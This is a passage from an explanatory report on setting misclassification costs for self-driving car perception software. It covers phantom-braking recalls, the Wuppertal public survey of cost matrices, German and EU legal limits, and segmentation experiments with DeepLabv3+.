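The ratio also requires an estimate of the harm a false alarm does, and US recalls and investigations provide some evidence. In May 2026, Hyundai recalled 421,078 Tucson and Santa Cruz vehicles because their emergency braking could activate too early (NHTSA, 2026). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316*, Hyundai attributed this to camera software that is "conservatively tuned" to detect impending frontal crashes, and warned that a vehicle following closely could hit the braking car from behind. Consumer Reports (2026) counts 376 reports by late April, including four rear-end crashes and four injuries.

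A much larger case ended with no action against the manufacturer. In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating complaints that Tesla cars slowed suddenly for no visible reason while cruise control or a more advanced assistance system was on. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at motorway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA counted about 25,900 incidents but identified no collisions, and new reports fell to three in the first half of 2026. It closed the investigation on 29 June 2026, citing a "low demonstrated hazard", but added that this did not rule out a safety defect (NHTSA, *Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2026).

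Honda's record is worse. When NHTSA moved its investigation of CR-V and Accord models to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage, it counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related to needless emergency braking. In July, Blank (2026) told Honda's US dealers in *Product Update* to install new braking software on certain 2018–2020 Accords and 2017–2019 CR-Vs because the cars might slow unexpectedly. NHTSA opened another engineering analysis of the Honda Insight and Passport (*Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*).

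| Vehicles | Number of vehicles | Reports | Crashes | Regulatory step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y, 2021–2022 | 695,000 | About 25,900 | 0 | Closed June 2026 |
| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz, 2025–2026 | 421,078 | 376 | 4 | Recalled May 2026 |
| Honda Insight 2019–2022 and Passport 2019–2023 | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | Engineering analysis opened |

That is about one crash per 94 reports for Hyundai, one per 158 for the Insight and Passport, and none in 25,900 for Tesla. These are not crash rates per needless stop, because drivers are probably more likely to report braking that led to a crash. The braking also differed, since Tesla drivers lost some speed and usually overrode the car with the accelerator, whereas emergency braking can be much harder. The Tesla figures may understate the harm for a robotaxi, which has no driver to press the accelerator.

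Heavier vehicles may have a worse record. *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo*, an article in the US trucking magazine Land Line, describes an NHTSA investigation, begun in 2023, of Freightliner and Western Star trucks. The regulator had reviewed hundreds of reports of false activations, of which 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. Needless braking can also happen without a wrong label. Paccar recalled more than 6,000 trucks because their software estimated the radar's mounting position incorrectly and could treat a real, slow vehicle in the left lane as being in the truck's path.

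The cost ratio depends heavily on how much harm needless braking does. Suppose that hitting a person is 20 times as bad as a rear-end crash and that half of all misses lead to hitting someone. A miss then costs as much as 10 rear-end crashes. If one needless stop in 100 causes a rear-end crash, the cost ratio is 10 / 0.01 = 1,000. If only one in 10,000 does, the ratio is 100,000. This calculation leaves out discomfort and delay, which in the second case could easily matter more than the crashes. Including them would lower the ratio. The figure of 20 is a judgement about how to compare injuries and can't be derived from crash records. Researchers have also asked the public to make such comparisons.

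### Pricing traffic-sign errors in euros

In *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Kamale and colleagues (2023) carried out much of this procedure for ten German traffic signs. They assigned each sign a driving action and built a cost matrix in thousands of euros from estimated costs of traffic-sign violations, such as fines and vehicle damage. Their subscripts put the true sign before the predicted one, so the matrix's rows and columns have to be swapped to match c(predicted, actual) here.

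The label that makes a car drive more cautiously is not always the safer one. Liu and colleagues point out that mistaking a 30 mph speed limit sign for a stop sign is more dangerous than mistaking it for a 15 mph sign. A car that stops in moving traffic can cause a crash, as the rear-end collisions in the Hyundai and Honda cases suggest.

They also replaced the expected cost with a more cautious measure, conditional value-at-risk, which is the average cost over the worst cases, here the worst 10%. Suppose one label costs €2,000 whatever the sign turns out to be, and another costs nothing in 99% of cases and €100,000 in the remaining 1%. The second label has the lower expected cost, at €1,000, but it costs an average of €10,000 over its worst 10% of cases. The first still costs €2,000 over its worst 10%, so it is the better choice under the cautious measure. This helps against rare disasters,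 but it adds a setting that someone has to justify, the share of cases that count as worst.

To test the method, Liu and colleagues took images from a public German traffic-sign dataset and degraded them with low resolution and random noise, which lessened as the simulated car approached the sign. The car committed to a label only when its risk, averaged over time, fell to €10,000 or less. For a sign that was costly to misread, it committed only at the last of six time steps. When the image was poor, the method often chose the construction label because the action for that sign, going slowly and carefully, did little harm whatever the true sign was, as with "pole" in the three-class example. Three of the signs triggered the same action, so confusing them carried no penalty.

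Choosing the label with the lowest risk, instead of the most probable sign, improved the share of correct actions by nearly 20%. The test checked whether the car would have chosen the right action on artificially degraded pictures. It involved no driving, and Liu and colleagues left the design of a controller that uses these risks to future work. Euro amounts make different kinds of error easy to compare, but a fine may have little to do with the harm the violation does. Liu and colleagues call the costs user-specific, so another team could enter its own.

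### Why one number per pair of classes is too coarse

The car's stopping distance gives an idea of how much speed and distance change the cost of a miss. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, give a formula for a comfortable stop, where s is speed in km/h, t is reaction time in seconds and f is the friction between tyres and road:

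$$\text{stopping distance in metres} = \frac{s\,t}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250 f}$$

At 30 mph with a reaction time of one second, the car needs 25.84 metres to stop on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 50.72 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). At 60 mph on a dry road, the same formula gives about 77 metres.

Suppose the software misses a person 80 metres ahead on a dry road. At 30 mph, the car can travel for about four more seconds, or 54 metres, before it has to start reacting. In that time, a camera that records 17 frames a second would give the software nearly 70 more chances to find the person. At 60 mph, the software would get about two more chances. The error is the same at both speeds, but at 30 mph a later frame will probably correct it.

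A fixed cost averages over such situations and can be wrong in each of them. Suppose half of all misses happen close to the car and cost 1,000, the other half happen far away and cost 10, and every false alarm costs 1. The average miss then costs 505, which gives a threshold of about 0.2%, but the right threshold would be 0.1% for near objects and 9.1% for distant ones. With the 0.2% threshold, the car would treat a nearby shape with a 0.15% chance of being a person as road when it should brake, and it would brake for a distant shape with a 1% chance when it should wait for a better view.

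The cost of a false alarm also varies. Stopping for a nonexistent obstacle is a nuisance at walking pace on an empty street, but it can cause a serious crash on a motorway with a lorry close behind. Higher speed can therefore raise the costs of both false alarms and missed detections, and the ratio between them may rise or fall.

Vassilev and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also argue that confidence requirements depend on the situation. In their test, a group of networks must reach a set average confidence in a stop sign before the car comes within its stopping distance. They note that a slow warehouse robot could manage with a lower requirement than a fast car. Their requirement sets how well the networks must recognise a real sign, and it rises with the danger, whereas the threshold for reporting a person falls as a miss becomes more harmful.

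One remedy is to use a separate matrix for each combination of speed and distance. With Chan and colleagues' six groups of classes, three speed bands and three distance bands, a team would need nine matrices and would have to set 270 costs instead of 30. It could reduce the work by setting the 30 costs once and multiplying the cost of each miss by a factor that depends on how much room the car has left to stop. Some researchers instead weight each object by its distance or time to collision during training.

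In segmentation, the rule chooses a label for each pixel, but the harm comes from what the car does about a whole object. One stray "human" pixel on an empty road will rarely make the car brake, and a person remains detectable even if the software mislabels part of one leg. If a team estimates that missing a person is 100 times as harmful as a needless stop, entering 100 in a per-pixel matrix will not necessarily produce that trade-off on the road. The team would still have to measure how many people the software misses and how often the car stops needlessly at each setting.

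## Asking the public for the costs, and the limits set by law

No one can work out from crash records alone how many rear-end collisions are as bad as one injured pedestrian. Chan and colleagues asked the public directly for misclassification costs, in an online survey they ran from Wuppertal, Germany, between June 2019 and November 2020. The 520 participants gave 5,045 answers about how bad it would be for a driving system to mistake one kind of object for another. Chan and colleagues treat the survey as an experiment and neither recommend nor advise against using the resulting costs in a car.

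### What the participants rated

Each question showed a street photograph from Cityscapes with one object marked in red, such as a pedestrian. The participant rated how severe it would be if the software assigned that object to each of the other five groups of classes. The six groups were:

- driveable ground, which means road
- non-driveable ground, which means pavement and terrain
- static objects, such as buildings, walls, poles and vegetation
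- info, which means traffic lights and signs
- humans, both on foot and riding
- dynamic objects, which means vehicles, including bicycles and motorcycles.

Participants used sliders with seven positions, from 1 to 1,000,000, each ten times the one before. A rating of 1 meant an error as serious as confusing a car with a bus. The survey described 10 as "nearly harmless", 100 as "fairly harmless" and 1,000,000 as "fatal". Chan and colleagues chose tenfold steps because, in their earlier experiments, a network's labels changed gradually only when the costs varied on that scale.

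Each answer fills one column of the cost matrix, because the marked object is the actual class and the sliders represent the possible predictions. The average participant answered about ten questions, giving nearly 50 ratings.

Chan and colleagues also randomly assigned each participant to answer the whole survey as if they were either a passenger in the self-driving car (2,744 answers) or a road user outside it (2,301 answers). The researchers chose these perspectives because people were already debating publicly whether such cars should protect their passengers first.

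### The cost matrices

The table shows the average costs as exponents of ten, first for passengers and then for outsiders, so 4.74 means 10^4.74, or about 55,000. As before, rows are predicted classes and columns are actual classes.

| | Driveable | Non-driveable | Static | Info | Human | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Driveable** | 0 cost | 4.12 / 4.42 | 3.97 / 4.36 | 3.75 / 4.00 | 4.74 / 5.51 | 3.97 / 4.71 |
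| **Non-driveable** | 3.90 / 3.71 | 0 cost | 2.70 / 2.72 | 3.18 / 3.06 | 3.42 / 3.99 | 3.30 / 3.40 |
| **Static** | 3.34 / 3.70 | 2.50 / 2.13 | 0 cost | 2.70 / 2.41 | 3.51 / 3.56 | 3.07 / 3.46 |
| **Info** | 2.96 / 2.97 | 2.96 / 2.46 | 2.76 / 2.79 | 0 cost | 3.51 / 3.70 | 3.13 / 3.08 |
| **Human** | 3.72 / 4.03 | 3.00 / 3.04 | 3.05 / 3.16 | 3.41 / 3.40 | 0 cost | 3.18 / 3.50 |
| **Dynamic** | 3.41 / 3.77 | 3.17 / 2.84 | 3.05 / 3.14 | 3.41 / 3.34 | 3.18 / 3.14 | 0 cost |

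Passengers and outsiders both gave their highest cost to mistaking a human for driveable ground, but outsiders rated this error about six times as severe as passengers did. Chan and colleagues found an even larger gap between women and men for this error, with averages of 10^5.65 and 10^4.60 respectively.

Labels depend on the ratios between costs, so the cost of the opposite error matters just as much. The next table compares the two errors for each group and gives the probability above which the software would report a human if the only other possible label were road.

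| Group | Human taken for road | Road taken for human | Cost ratio | Report a human above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 55,000 | 5,200 | 10 | 8.7% |
| Outsiders | 324,000 | 10,700 | 30 | 3.2% |
| Women | 447,000 | 13,800 | 32 | 3.0% |
| Men | 40,000 | 5,400 | 7 | 11.9% |

Women gave a higher average rating than men in 27 of the 30 cells, and outsiders gave the higher average in 20. The women's cost for a missed human is 11 times the men's, but their cost ratio is only about four times as high because they also rated false alarms as more severe. Chan and colleagues therefore warn that higher ratings for errors involving humans don't necessarily make the software better at detecting humans.

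When the choice is between a human and road, all four groups wanted more caution than equal costs provide. Their ratios of 7 to 32 are far below the 1,000 or more from the earlier calculation, which used invented rear-end crash rates. Either the participants thought needless braking was more dangerous than that calculation assumed, or they weren't thinking in terms of crash rates.

The results for humans and vehicles are stranger. In all four matrices, mistaking a human for a dynamic object is the least severe of the five possible errors about a human. Passengers rated it as severe as the reverse error, but outsiders rated it less than half as severe. If human and vehicle were the only options, software using the outsiders' matrix would therefore report a human only when the probability of one was above about 70%, compared with 50% if the two errors were rated equally severe.

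This doesn't fit the crash in Tempe well, where the Uber car mistook a woman pushing a bicycle for a vehicle and drove on. To rate an error, participants had to guess what the car would do next, and they may have assumed that it would brake or swerve for anything in its way. One wrote that confusing different static or dynamic objects was less serious because the car should be programmed to swerve in any case.

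The pattern may also explain why the network Chan and colleagues tested overlooked fewer people with the passengers' and men's matrices than with the other two. The passengers' and men's matrices reflect less caution about confusing humans with road, but more about confusing them with vehicles and static objects.

### How to average the answers

Chan and colleagues recorded each slider position as an exponent from 0 to 6 and averaged the exponents. For ratings of 10^x₁ to 10^xₙ, this gives the geometric mean, which can be very different from the ordinary, arithmetic mean:

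$$\text{geometric} = 10^{(x_1 + \dots + x_n)/n} \qquad \text{arithmetic} = \frac{10^{x_1} + \dots + 10^{x_n}}{n}$$

Suppose two people rate the cost of a missed human at 10^2 and 10^6. The geometric mean is 10,000, and the arithmetic mean is about 500,000. If a false alarm costs 5,000, the geometric mean gives a cost ratio of 2 and a threshold of 33%, while the arithmetic mean gives a ratio of 100 and a threshold of 1%. Whoever chooses the averaging method can therefore affect the car's behaviour more than the participants do.

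Extreme answers can strongly affect the arithmetic mean. If 90 people choose 1,000 and ten choose 1,000,000, the arithmetic mean is 100,900, and the ten highest answers account for 99% of it. The geometric mean is about 2,000, and the median is 1,000.

The arithmetic mean can still be defended because, used in the cost-based rule, it produces the labels with the lowest total expected cost across all participants. But this argument holds only if a unit of cost means the same to everyone. Here the unit is the harm of confusing a car with a bus, so someone who considers that mistake trivial will rate everything else as many times worse and count for more in the total.

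Averaging exponents removes this problem if the same people rate both errors. A participant who rates everything ten times as high raises the group's averages for misses and false alarms by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. But a step from 1 to 10 counts as much as a step from 100,000 to 1,000,000, even though the second adds far more cost. For a survey with such a vague unit, the geometric mean seems the better choice, but a team using the results should also check how many labels change under the arithmetic mean.

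Neither method can recover answers that the scale did not allow. The women's average exponent for mistaking a human for road was 5.65, out of a maximum of 6. Every answer below the maximum was at least one full step below it, so at least 65% of the women's answers must have been at the maximum, and by the same reasoning at least 51% of the outsiders'. Some of these participants might have chosen a higher value on a longer scale.

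The cost ratios also depend on the size of the slider's steps. If participants went mainly by the words, and pushed the slider to the end because a person might die, then Chan and colleagues chose the number attached to that answer. With steps of two instead of ten, the same slider positions would give cost ratios between about 1.8 and 2.9 for confusing a human with road, instead of 7 to 32, and thresholds between 26% and 35%. The survey shows fairly clearly that people consider a missed human worse than a false alarm, but the size of the ratio depends heavily on how the slider was labelled.

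### Do the groups really differ?

To test whether the groups' matrices differed by more than chance, Chan and colleagues calculated an F-statistic, the variance between the groups divided by the variance within them. They then randomly shuffled the answers between the two groups a million times, recalculating the F-statistic each time. It was larger than for the real data in 0.52% of the shuffles comparing passengers and outsiders (p = 0.52%), and in none of those comparing women and men.

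These p-values are probably too small. Chan and colleagues shuffled individual answers, but each participant gave about ten, and a person who tends to push sliders to the right will do so repeatedly. In the real data, all of that person's answers are in one group, while shuffling spreads them across both. The shuffled groups are therefore more alike than two real groups of people with the same opinions would be. Shuffling whole participants would have avoided this. The gender result is more likely to survive such a correction than the perspective result.

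Chan and colleagues assigned the perspectives at random, so a real difference between passengers and outsiders would be an effect of the instruction. They could not assign gender, so the difference between women and men might partly reflect other differences, such as their fields of study or how often they drive.

Self-interest doesn't fully explain the effect of perspective. Outsiders are the ones a car might run over, but they also gave a higher cost than passengers to taking a static object for road, about 23,000 compared with 9,300. That error endangers the passengers, since the car could drive into a wall. Imagining the scene from outside the car may have made people rate errors as more severe.

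Chan and colleagues also summed the differences between matrices over all cells. The total was 4.02 between passengers and outsiders, 3.64 between women and men, and 14.40 between all participants and equal costs. They conclude that the public disagrees with equal costs much more than its members disagree with each other. The last total depends on which constant represents equal costs, and that choice is arbitrary. The cost ratios don't depend on that constant, and for humans and road they support the same conclusion. The women's ratio of 32 is less than five times the men's ratio of 7, but the men's ratio is seven times the ratio of 1 that equal costs imply.

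### Who answered, and what they could see

The participants were volunteers, and most were young. Of the 509 who gave their age, 55% were between 19 and 24, 22% were younger, and only 15 were over 39. About 85% had a driving licence. Chan and colleagues suspect that people who cared about AI or automated driving were more likely to take part, and they point out that the participants all came from one region.

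The 412 people who answered rated the task's difficulty at 3.04 on average, on a scale from 1 (very simple) to 5 (extremely complicated). Some said they couldn't interpret the numbers, and one suggested school grades or a scale from 1 to 10 instead. Another realised only during the survey which errors to rate as more severe, so early and late answers from the same person may not be comparable.

The photographs were of little help to outsiders because everyone saw the view from the car, and only a line of text instructed outsiders to imagine themselves elsewhere. A photograph also doesn't show how fast the car is moving or whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road.

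Participants also didn't see what effect their ratings would have. A cautious person might rate every error as severe to make the car more careful, but raising the costs of false alarms along with those of misses cancels much of the effect. Chan and colleagues say participants probably didn't foresee this. They suggest showing people a bird's-eye view of the pedestrians that the software would detect or overlook under the costs they gave, or asking for their ratings in a driving simulation.

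A larger and older sample would probably still rate missing a person as worse than braking for nothing. The exact costs, particularly those for confusing people with vehicles, are much less certain.

### What a cost may take into account

Even a perfect survey couldn't justify every cost, because some preferences conflict with the law. German rules are the natural comparison for a German survey, and a 2026 briefing by the research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament, describes the country as a pioneer in legislation on automated driving.

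In 2016, Germany's transport minister appointed an ethics commission of legal scholars, scientists, representatives of industry and the churches, and others, led by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio. Its report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules. In August 2017, the government adopted an action plan to implement them, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. Three of the rules are directly relevant to misclassification costs.

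Rule 5 calls for cars to prevent accidents wherever practically possible, drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. Taken literally, "as little risk as possible" would require an unlimited cost ratio and a car that brakes for everything. Chan and colleagues argue that the wording treats a trade-off as a simple minimisation. A car that nobody can use prevents none of the accidents that human drivers cause, and the commission itself justifies automated driving by its promise to reduce harm overall.

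Rule 7 requires cars to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. Chan and colleagues think this could translate into strongly asymmetric costs, with humans valued far above everything else. The rule is hard to apply to the survey's groups because driving into a "static object" may injure the people in the car, so its cost is not only property damage, and because Cityscapes has no class for animals.

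Rule 9 forbids offsetting victims against one another. *Ethical guidelines for self-driving automobiles* (2017) explains that the rule prohibits distinguishing between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. But the commission says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable if it reduces the risk to every road user equally. Chan and colleagues conclude that engineers may use overall injury statistics to set a cost matrix, because they set it before anyone knows who will be in danger. Engineers may not base it on a decision about which particular person to sacrifice.

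In 2021, Germany added similar limits to its road traffic act. Section 1e requires a car with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must take into account the importance of what is at stake, with human life as the highest priority. If every option endangers human life, the system may not give people different weight based on personal characteristics.

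In August 2022, the European Commission adopted approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which included the same ban on weighing people by personal characteristics. The rules also prohibited ranking the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of its occupants. A manufacturer therefore couldn't defend costs that put outsiders second by saying that its customers prefer them. The survey's passengers did not ask for such costs. They rated mistaking a human for road about six times as severe as mistaking a static object for road, even though they would be in the car when it hit the object.

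None of these rules contains a cost ratio. They allow a higher cost for missing a human than for a false alarm, but a manufacturer could comply with them using a ratio of 10 or 1,000. They also apply to the behaviour of the whole car, so a planner that slows down for uncertain objects could compensate for perception software that uses equal costs. Anyone who sets costs for German roads should also check the approval details in the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance on approving and operating autonomous vehicles that a law of May 2026 amended.

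Suppose a team splits "human" into "adult" and "child" and sets the cost of missing a child at twice that of missing an adult. If it does this because it considers a child's life worth more, it is weighing people by age. But the team might have found that a missed child is twice as likely to be hit, because children run into the road without looking. The higher cost then reflects a higher risk, and German traffic regulations already require drivers to take special care around children, older people and people who need help. The same number could be acceptable or not depending on how the team arrived at it, which is a good reason to write the derivation down.

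Even then, the higher cost could cause trouble in the rare case where the car can avoid only one of two people. A safer design would use the child label to slow the car down early, but never to choose between people once a collision is unavoidable.

An expert group appointed by the European Commission went further in 2020 and, according to Chan and colleagues, would allow cars to behave differently around vulnerable road users, such as cyclists, wheelchair users and visually impaired people, to correct existing inequalities in who gets hurt. A single "human" class can't support this because it doesn't distinguish these groups. It may not even treat them equally, since one threshold for all humans will miss a larger share of people in wheelchairs if the network gives them lower confidence scores.

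### Should a poll decide?

The best-known attempt to collect moral preferences for self-driving cars is the Moral Machine, an online experiment by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018). It showed people a car that was about to kill someone whatever it did, and asked who should die. More than two million people from over 200 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions. They tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old.

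The first of these preferences is in line with rule 7, but rule 9 forbids the last. A car maker that followed the poll would therefore break the rules on age, however many people took part. Critics also object to some of the choices the experiment offered, such as the one between executives and homeless people. Chan and colleagues say that merely building such distinctions into a car's classes could violate basic human rights.

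The Wuppertal survey avoids the worst problems of the Moral Machine. It never asks anyone to choose between two people, and its classes contain no personal features. It also concerns a decision that every car with such software makes constantly, while a car may never encounter a Moral Machine dilemma. Chan and colleagues nevertheless accept that a survey can only show what people think, which may not be right. A majority could choose costs that disadvantage a minority, and an organised group could submit false answers to change the result. If regions disagree, as they did in the Moral Machine, someone also has to decide whose answers apply when a car crosses a border.

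Someone has to choose the misclassification costs, since the default rule also sets them. One reason to ask the public is that moral philosophers don't agree on a theory that would supply the numbers, and engineers have no mandate to decide how much risk pedestrians should bear. Safety standards for cars already appeal to public morality by defining a risk as unreasonable if it is "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". A survey is one way to find out what those concepts are. The European expert group also wanted the wider public to take part in such decisions.

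Some ethicists would prefer to ask the individual. Jason Millar, whose proposal Chan and colleagues discuss, compares the choice to medical decisions at the end of life, where doctors need the patient's informed consent. He considers a car that must either hit a child or swerve into a tunnel wall and kill its passenger, and argues that the engineer shouldn't make that decision for the passenger. The comparison is weak for misclassification costs, because a patient's decision mainly affects the patient, whereas a passenger who chose a low cost for missed pedestrians would put other people at risk without their consent. There may not even be a private owner to ask. The German government's Bundestag bill for the 2021 law assumed that private citizens would not be the registered keepers of such vehicles in the foreseeable future.

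The public is probably better at judging outcomes than at filling in a cost matrix. Suppose participants compare three settings of the same software on the same recorded drives:

| Setting | People missed | Needless hard stops |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 |
| B | 10 | 100 |
| C | 5 | 600 |

Someone who prefers B to A accepts 95 more needless stops to avoid ten misses, so they must think a missed person is at least 9.5 times as bad as a needless stop. If they also prefer B to C, they would not accept 500 more stops to avoid five more misses, so they must think a missed person is at most 100 times as bad. Further comparisons could narrow this range. Participants wouldn't need to understand probabilities or guess what the car does after each error, because the results already include both.

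Such answers would still be only evidence for a decision. A regulator could exclude any preferences that the law forbids and use the rest to set a minimum cost ratio for missed people. The manufacturer would then have to show that its own costs meet the minimum and explain how it derived them. It would also remain responsible for the car, which it couldn't be if it simply adopted the result of an online poll.

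## Applying the costs when the label is chosen

A team can apply a cost matrix without retraining the network, because the matrix acts on probabilities the network already produces. Chan notes that a system can run several decision rules at once on the same network with negligible extra computation. The team can therefore compare two matrices on the same recordings and return to equal costs at any time.

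### Changing the rule of a trained network

The change takes five steps:

1. Take the full list of class probabilities before the software reduces it to a label, and correct them with data that played no part in training.
2. Expand the cost matrix from groups to all the classes that the network distinguishes.
3. Compute the expected cost of every label for each pixel or object.
4. Choose the label with the lowest expected cost.
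5. Count both the misses and the false alarms, and compare them with the counts under equal costs.

The correction in the first step is called calibration. A network is calibrated if about 10% of the pixels to which it gives a 10% probability of "human" really are human, and likewise for every other probability. The highest-probability rule works even with poor calibration, as long as the right class has the highest probability. A cost-based rule needs accurate probabilities because it may change the label at 9% or at 0.1%.

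In the second step, Chan and colleagues copied each group cost to every pair of classes from the two groups. The static group contains five of the 19 Cityscapes classes and the human group two (person and rider), so the cost of predicting "static" for a human appears in ten cells of the full matrix. Confusions within a group keep their small cost of 0.1. Every wrong label for a sky pixel has the same cost, so the probability that a pixel is sky doesn't affect the choice between the other labels.

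Grouping classes can change the chosen label even when the costs between groups are equal. Suppose a pixel has probabilities of 40% for road, 22% for car, 20% for lorry and 18% for bus. With equal costs for all 19 classes, the software picks "road". With a cost of 1 between groups and 0.1 within them, "road" has an expected cost of 0.6 and "car" has an expected cost of 0.438, so the software picks "car", even though mistaking a vehicle for road has the same cost as mistaking road for a vehicle. A team should therefore measure the effect of unequal costs by comparing them with equal costs between the same groups.

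The third step is a matrix multiplication. With 19 classes it takes 361 multiplications per pixel, or about 757 million for a Cityscapes frame, which is a light load for a graphics processor.

The same network can also serve two functions with different costs. *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception*, by Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues, treats driving into an object as much worse than stopping for nothing in a self-driving car. For emergency braking in a car with a human driver, it treats a needless stop as the very costly error and a missed chance to brake as the lesser one. A manufacturer that sells both functions should not use the same cost matrix for both.

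### The 2019 experiment with hand-set costs

Chan and colleagues presented an early test of such matrices at a computer-vision workshop in 2019. They used DeepLabv3+, a strong segmentation network of the time, already trained on Cityscapes, and changed only the decision rule. They tried equal costs, an "altruistic" matrix prioritizing other road users, and an "egoistic" matrix prioritizing the passenger. They set the costs by hand, between 1 and 1,000, and did not claim that the numbers represent either attitude accurately.

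In the altruistic matrix, mistaking a human for road costs 1,000 and mistaking road for a human costs 1. If only those two classes are possible, the software reports a human whenever the probability of one is above 0.1%. In the egoistic matrix, both errors cost 10. That matrix mainly protects the car from driving into walls and poles, because missing a static object costs 1,000 whatever the wrong label, while missing a human never costs more than 100. If a pixel could be either static or human, the software reports a human only if the probability of one is at least 91%.

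The table gives the results for person pixels in the parts of the image that usually show the street and the pavement.

| Costs | Recall, street | Precision, street | Recall, pavement | Precision, pavement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 94.98% | 89.87% | 93.93% | 88.36% |
| Altruistic | 99.81% | 41.12% | 99.86% | 39.42% |
| Egoistic | 70.07% | 93.88% | 54.81% | 95.07% |

These percentages are easier to judge as pixel counts. For every 100 real person pixels in the street region, choosing labels with equal costs misses 5 and adds 11 false ones. Altruistic costs reduce the missed pixels to 0.2 but raise the false ones to 143, which is about 27 extra false pixels for each missed pixel avoided. Egoistic costs raise the missed pixels to 30 and reduce the false ones to 5, which means missing about four more person pixels for each false one removed.

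Extra pixels around the outline of a real person do little harm, since the car has to react to that person anyway. But the altruistic matrix also produced many separate false person segments, as maps by Chan and colleagues show, though it missed almost no real ones. With the egoistic matrix, the network predicted almost no person segments, but most of those it did predict were correct.

The altruistic matrix also worsened results for buildings, which it was not meant to affect. In the street region, their precision fell from 81% to 23%, and their recall fell slightly. This is probably because taking a human for a static object costs only 100 in this matrix, a tenth of the cost of taking one for road, so "static" became a compromise label. For a pixel that the network considers 92% road, 7.95% static and 0.05% human, the expected costs are 1.30 for "road", 0.97 for "static" and 1.00 for "human".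 The software therefore picks "static", but it would pick "road" if the probability of a human were zero. The egoistic matrix reduced building precision further, to 15%, simply because it sets such a high cost on missing a building.

Between these extremes, the researchers also tried weighted averages of the three matrices, which the larger costs quickly dominate. A mixture of 99% equal and 1% altruistic costs already makes missing a human on the road 11 times as costly as the opposite error, and a half-and-half mixture makes it 500 times as costly. Averaging the exponents instead would explore moderate ratios more evenly, because it puts the halfway point between 1 and 1,000 at about 32.

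Chan and colleagues treated the network's raw outputs as probabilities, so the cost ratios they specified may differ from the ratios that took effect. They also left open how the changed labels would affect the steps after perception, such as combining camera data with data from other sensors and planning a path.

### The 2022 test of the survey's costs

Three years later, Chan and colleagues repeated the exercise on the 500 validation images of Cityscapes, using a version of DeepLabv3+ trained by Nvidia and the cost matrices from their public survey. The survey participants' costs for the human class were far less extreme than those used before. The table shows recall and precision for human pixels.

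| Costs | Human recall | Human precision | Mean IoU | Overlooked within 46.5 m | Overlooked within 20.6 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 91.8% | 88.2% | 90.0% | 745 | 90 |
| Passengers | 94.6% | 85.0% | 82.3% | 534 | 77 |
| Outsiders | 93.7% | 86.2% | 81.1% | 607 | 82 |
| Women | 94.0% | 86.0% | 80.9% | 599 | 81 |
| Men | 94.2% | 85.6% | 82.0% | 550 | 79 |
| All participants | 94.3% | 85.5% | 81.6% | – | – |

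The last two columns show results for people rather than pixels. The researchers assumed that a car needs 46.5 metres to brake from 50 km/h and 20.6 metres from 30 km/h. They counted a person as overlooked unless the software labelled more than half of that person's pixels as human.

The software overlooked fewer people with every survey matrix than with equal costs. Within the longer distance, the reduction was between 19% and 28%. It was smaller for people close to the car, between 9% and 14%, and with the best matrix the software still overlooked 77 of the 817 people there. Many of these 77 may be partly hidden, or the network may have given another label a high probability. At this distance, the groups differ by at most five people, which is too few to rank the groups.

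With the average matrix of all participants, the software missed 5.7 of every 100 human pixels instead of 8.2, and falsely labelled about 16 others as human instead of 12. That is about 1.5 extra false pixels for each missed pixel avoided, compared with 27 for the altruistic matrix. Chan and colleagues think the loss of precision could be acceptable, given the accidents it might prevent. However, they counted the people the software overlooked but not those it falsely detected, so a manufacturer can't work out from their figures how many needless stops the change would cause.

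The count of overlooked people also depends on the 50% limit. The researchers describe the new label images as nearly indistinguishable from the old ones, except that the human areas are slightly larger. That difference can raise a person's labelled share from 48% to 52%, so that the person counts as detected instead of "overlooked", although a planner would probably have reacted in both cases. A team that repeats the test should try several limits, including the 2019 paper's test of no overlap.

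Mean IoU fell by 8.4 points, but IoU for humans fell by only 1.4, so most of the decline must come from other groups. Average recall over all groups hardly changed, from 95.2% to 94.4%, while average precision fell from 94.0% to 85.3%. The survey's matrices assign a high cost to wrongly labelling a pixel as "road", so the software probably assigned road pixels it was unsure about to smaller groups. Losing a few of these pixels barely affects the road group, but it adds many false alarms to traffic signs relative to the size of that group.

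Several of the printed figures are inconsistent. The 2022 preprint reports 2,394 people within the 50 km/h braking distance and gives the 745 overlooked under equal costs as 18.9% of them, but 745 is 31% of 2,394. All five percentages fit a total between 3,943 and 3,952. The 2023 journal version by Chan and colleagues still reports the differences that follow from the counts, such as 211 more people overlooked with equal costs than with the passengers' costs, so the counts are probably right and the total of 2,394 is probably wrong. The preprint's text also lists outsiders as having the best mean IoU among the groups, 82.3%, while its table gives that value for passengers. The human IoU of 84.1% for equal costs should be about 82% if the researchers calculated it from the same pixels as precision and recall. These inconsistencies do not affect the finding that the survey matrices reduced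 the number of overlooked people, but the pixel trade-offs calculated above are approximate.

Both experiments are several years old, and DeepLabv3+ dates from 2018. A better network would leave fewer doubtful pixels for the costs to affect, so these results don't show how large the changes would be in a current car.

### Why higher ratings can make detection less sensitive

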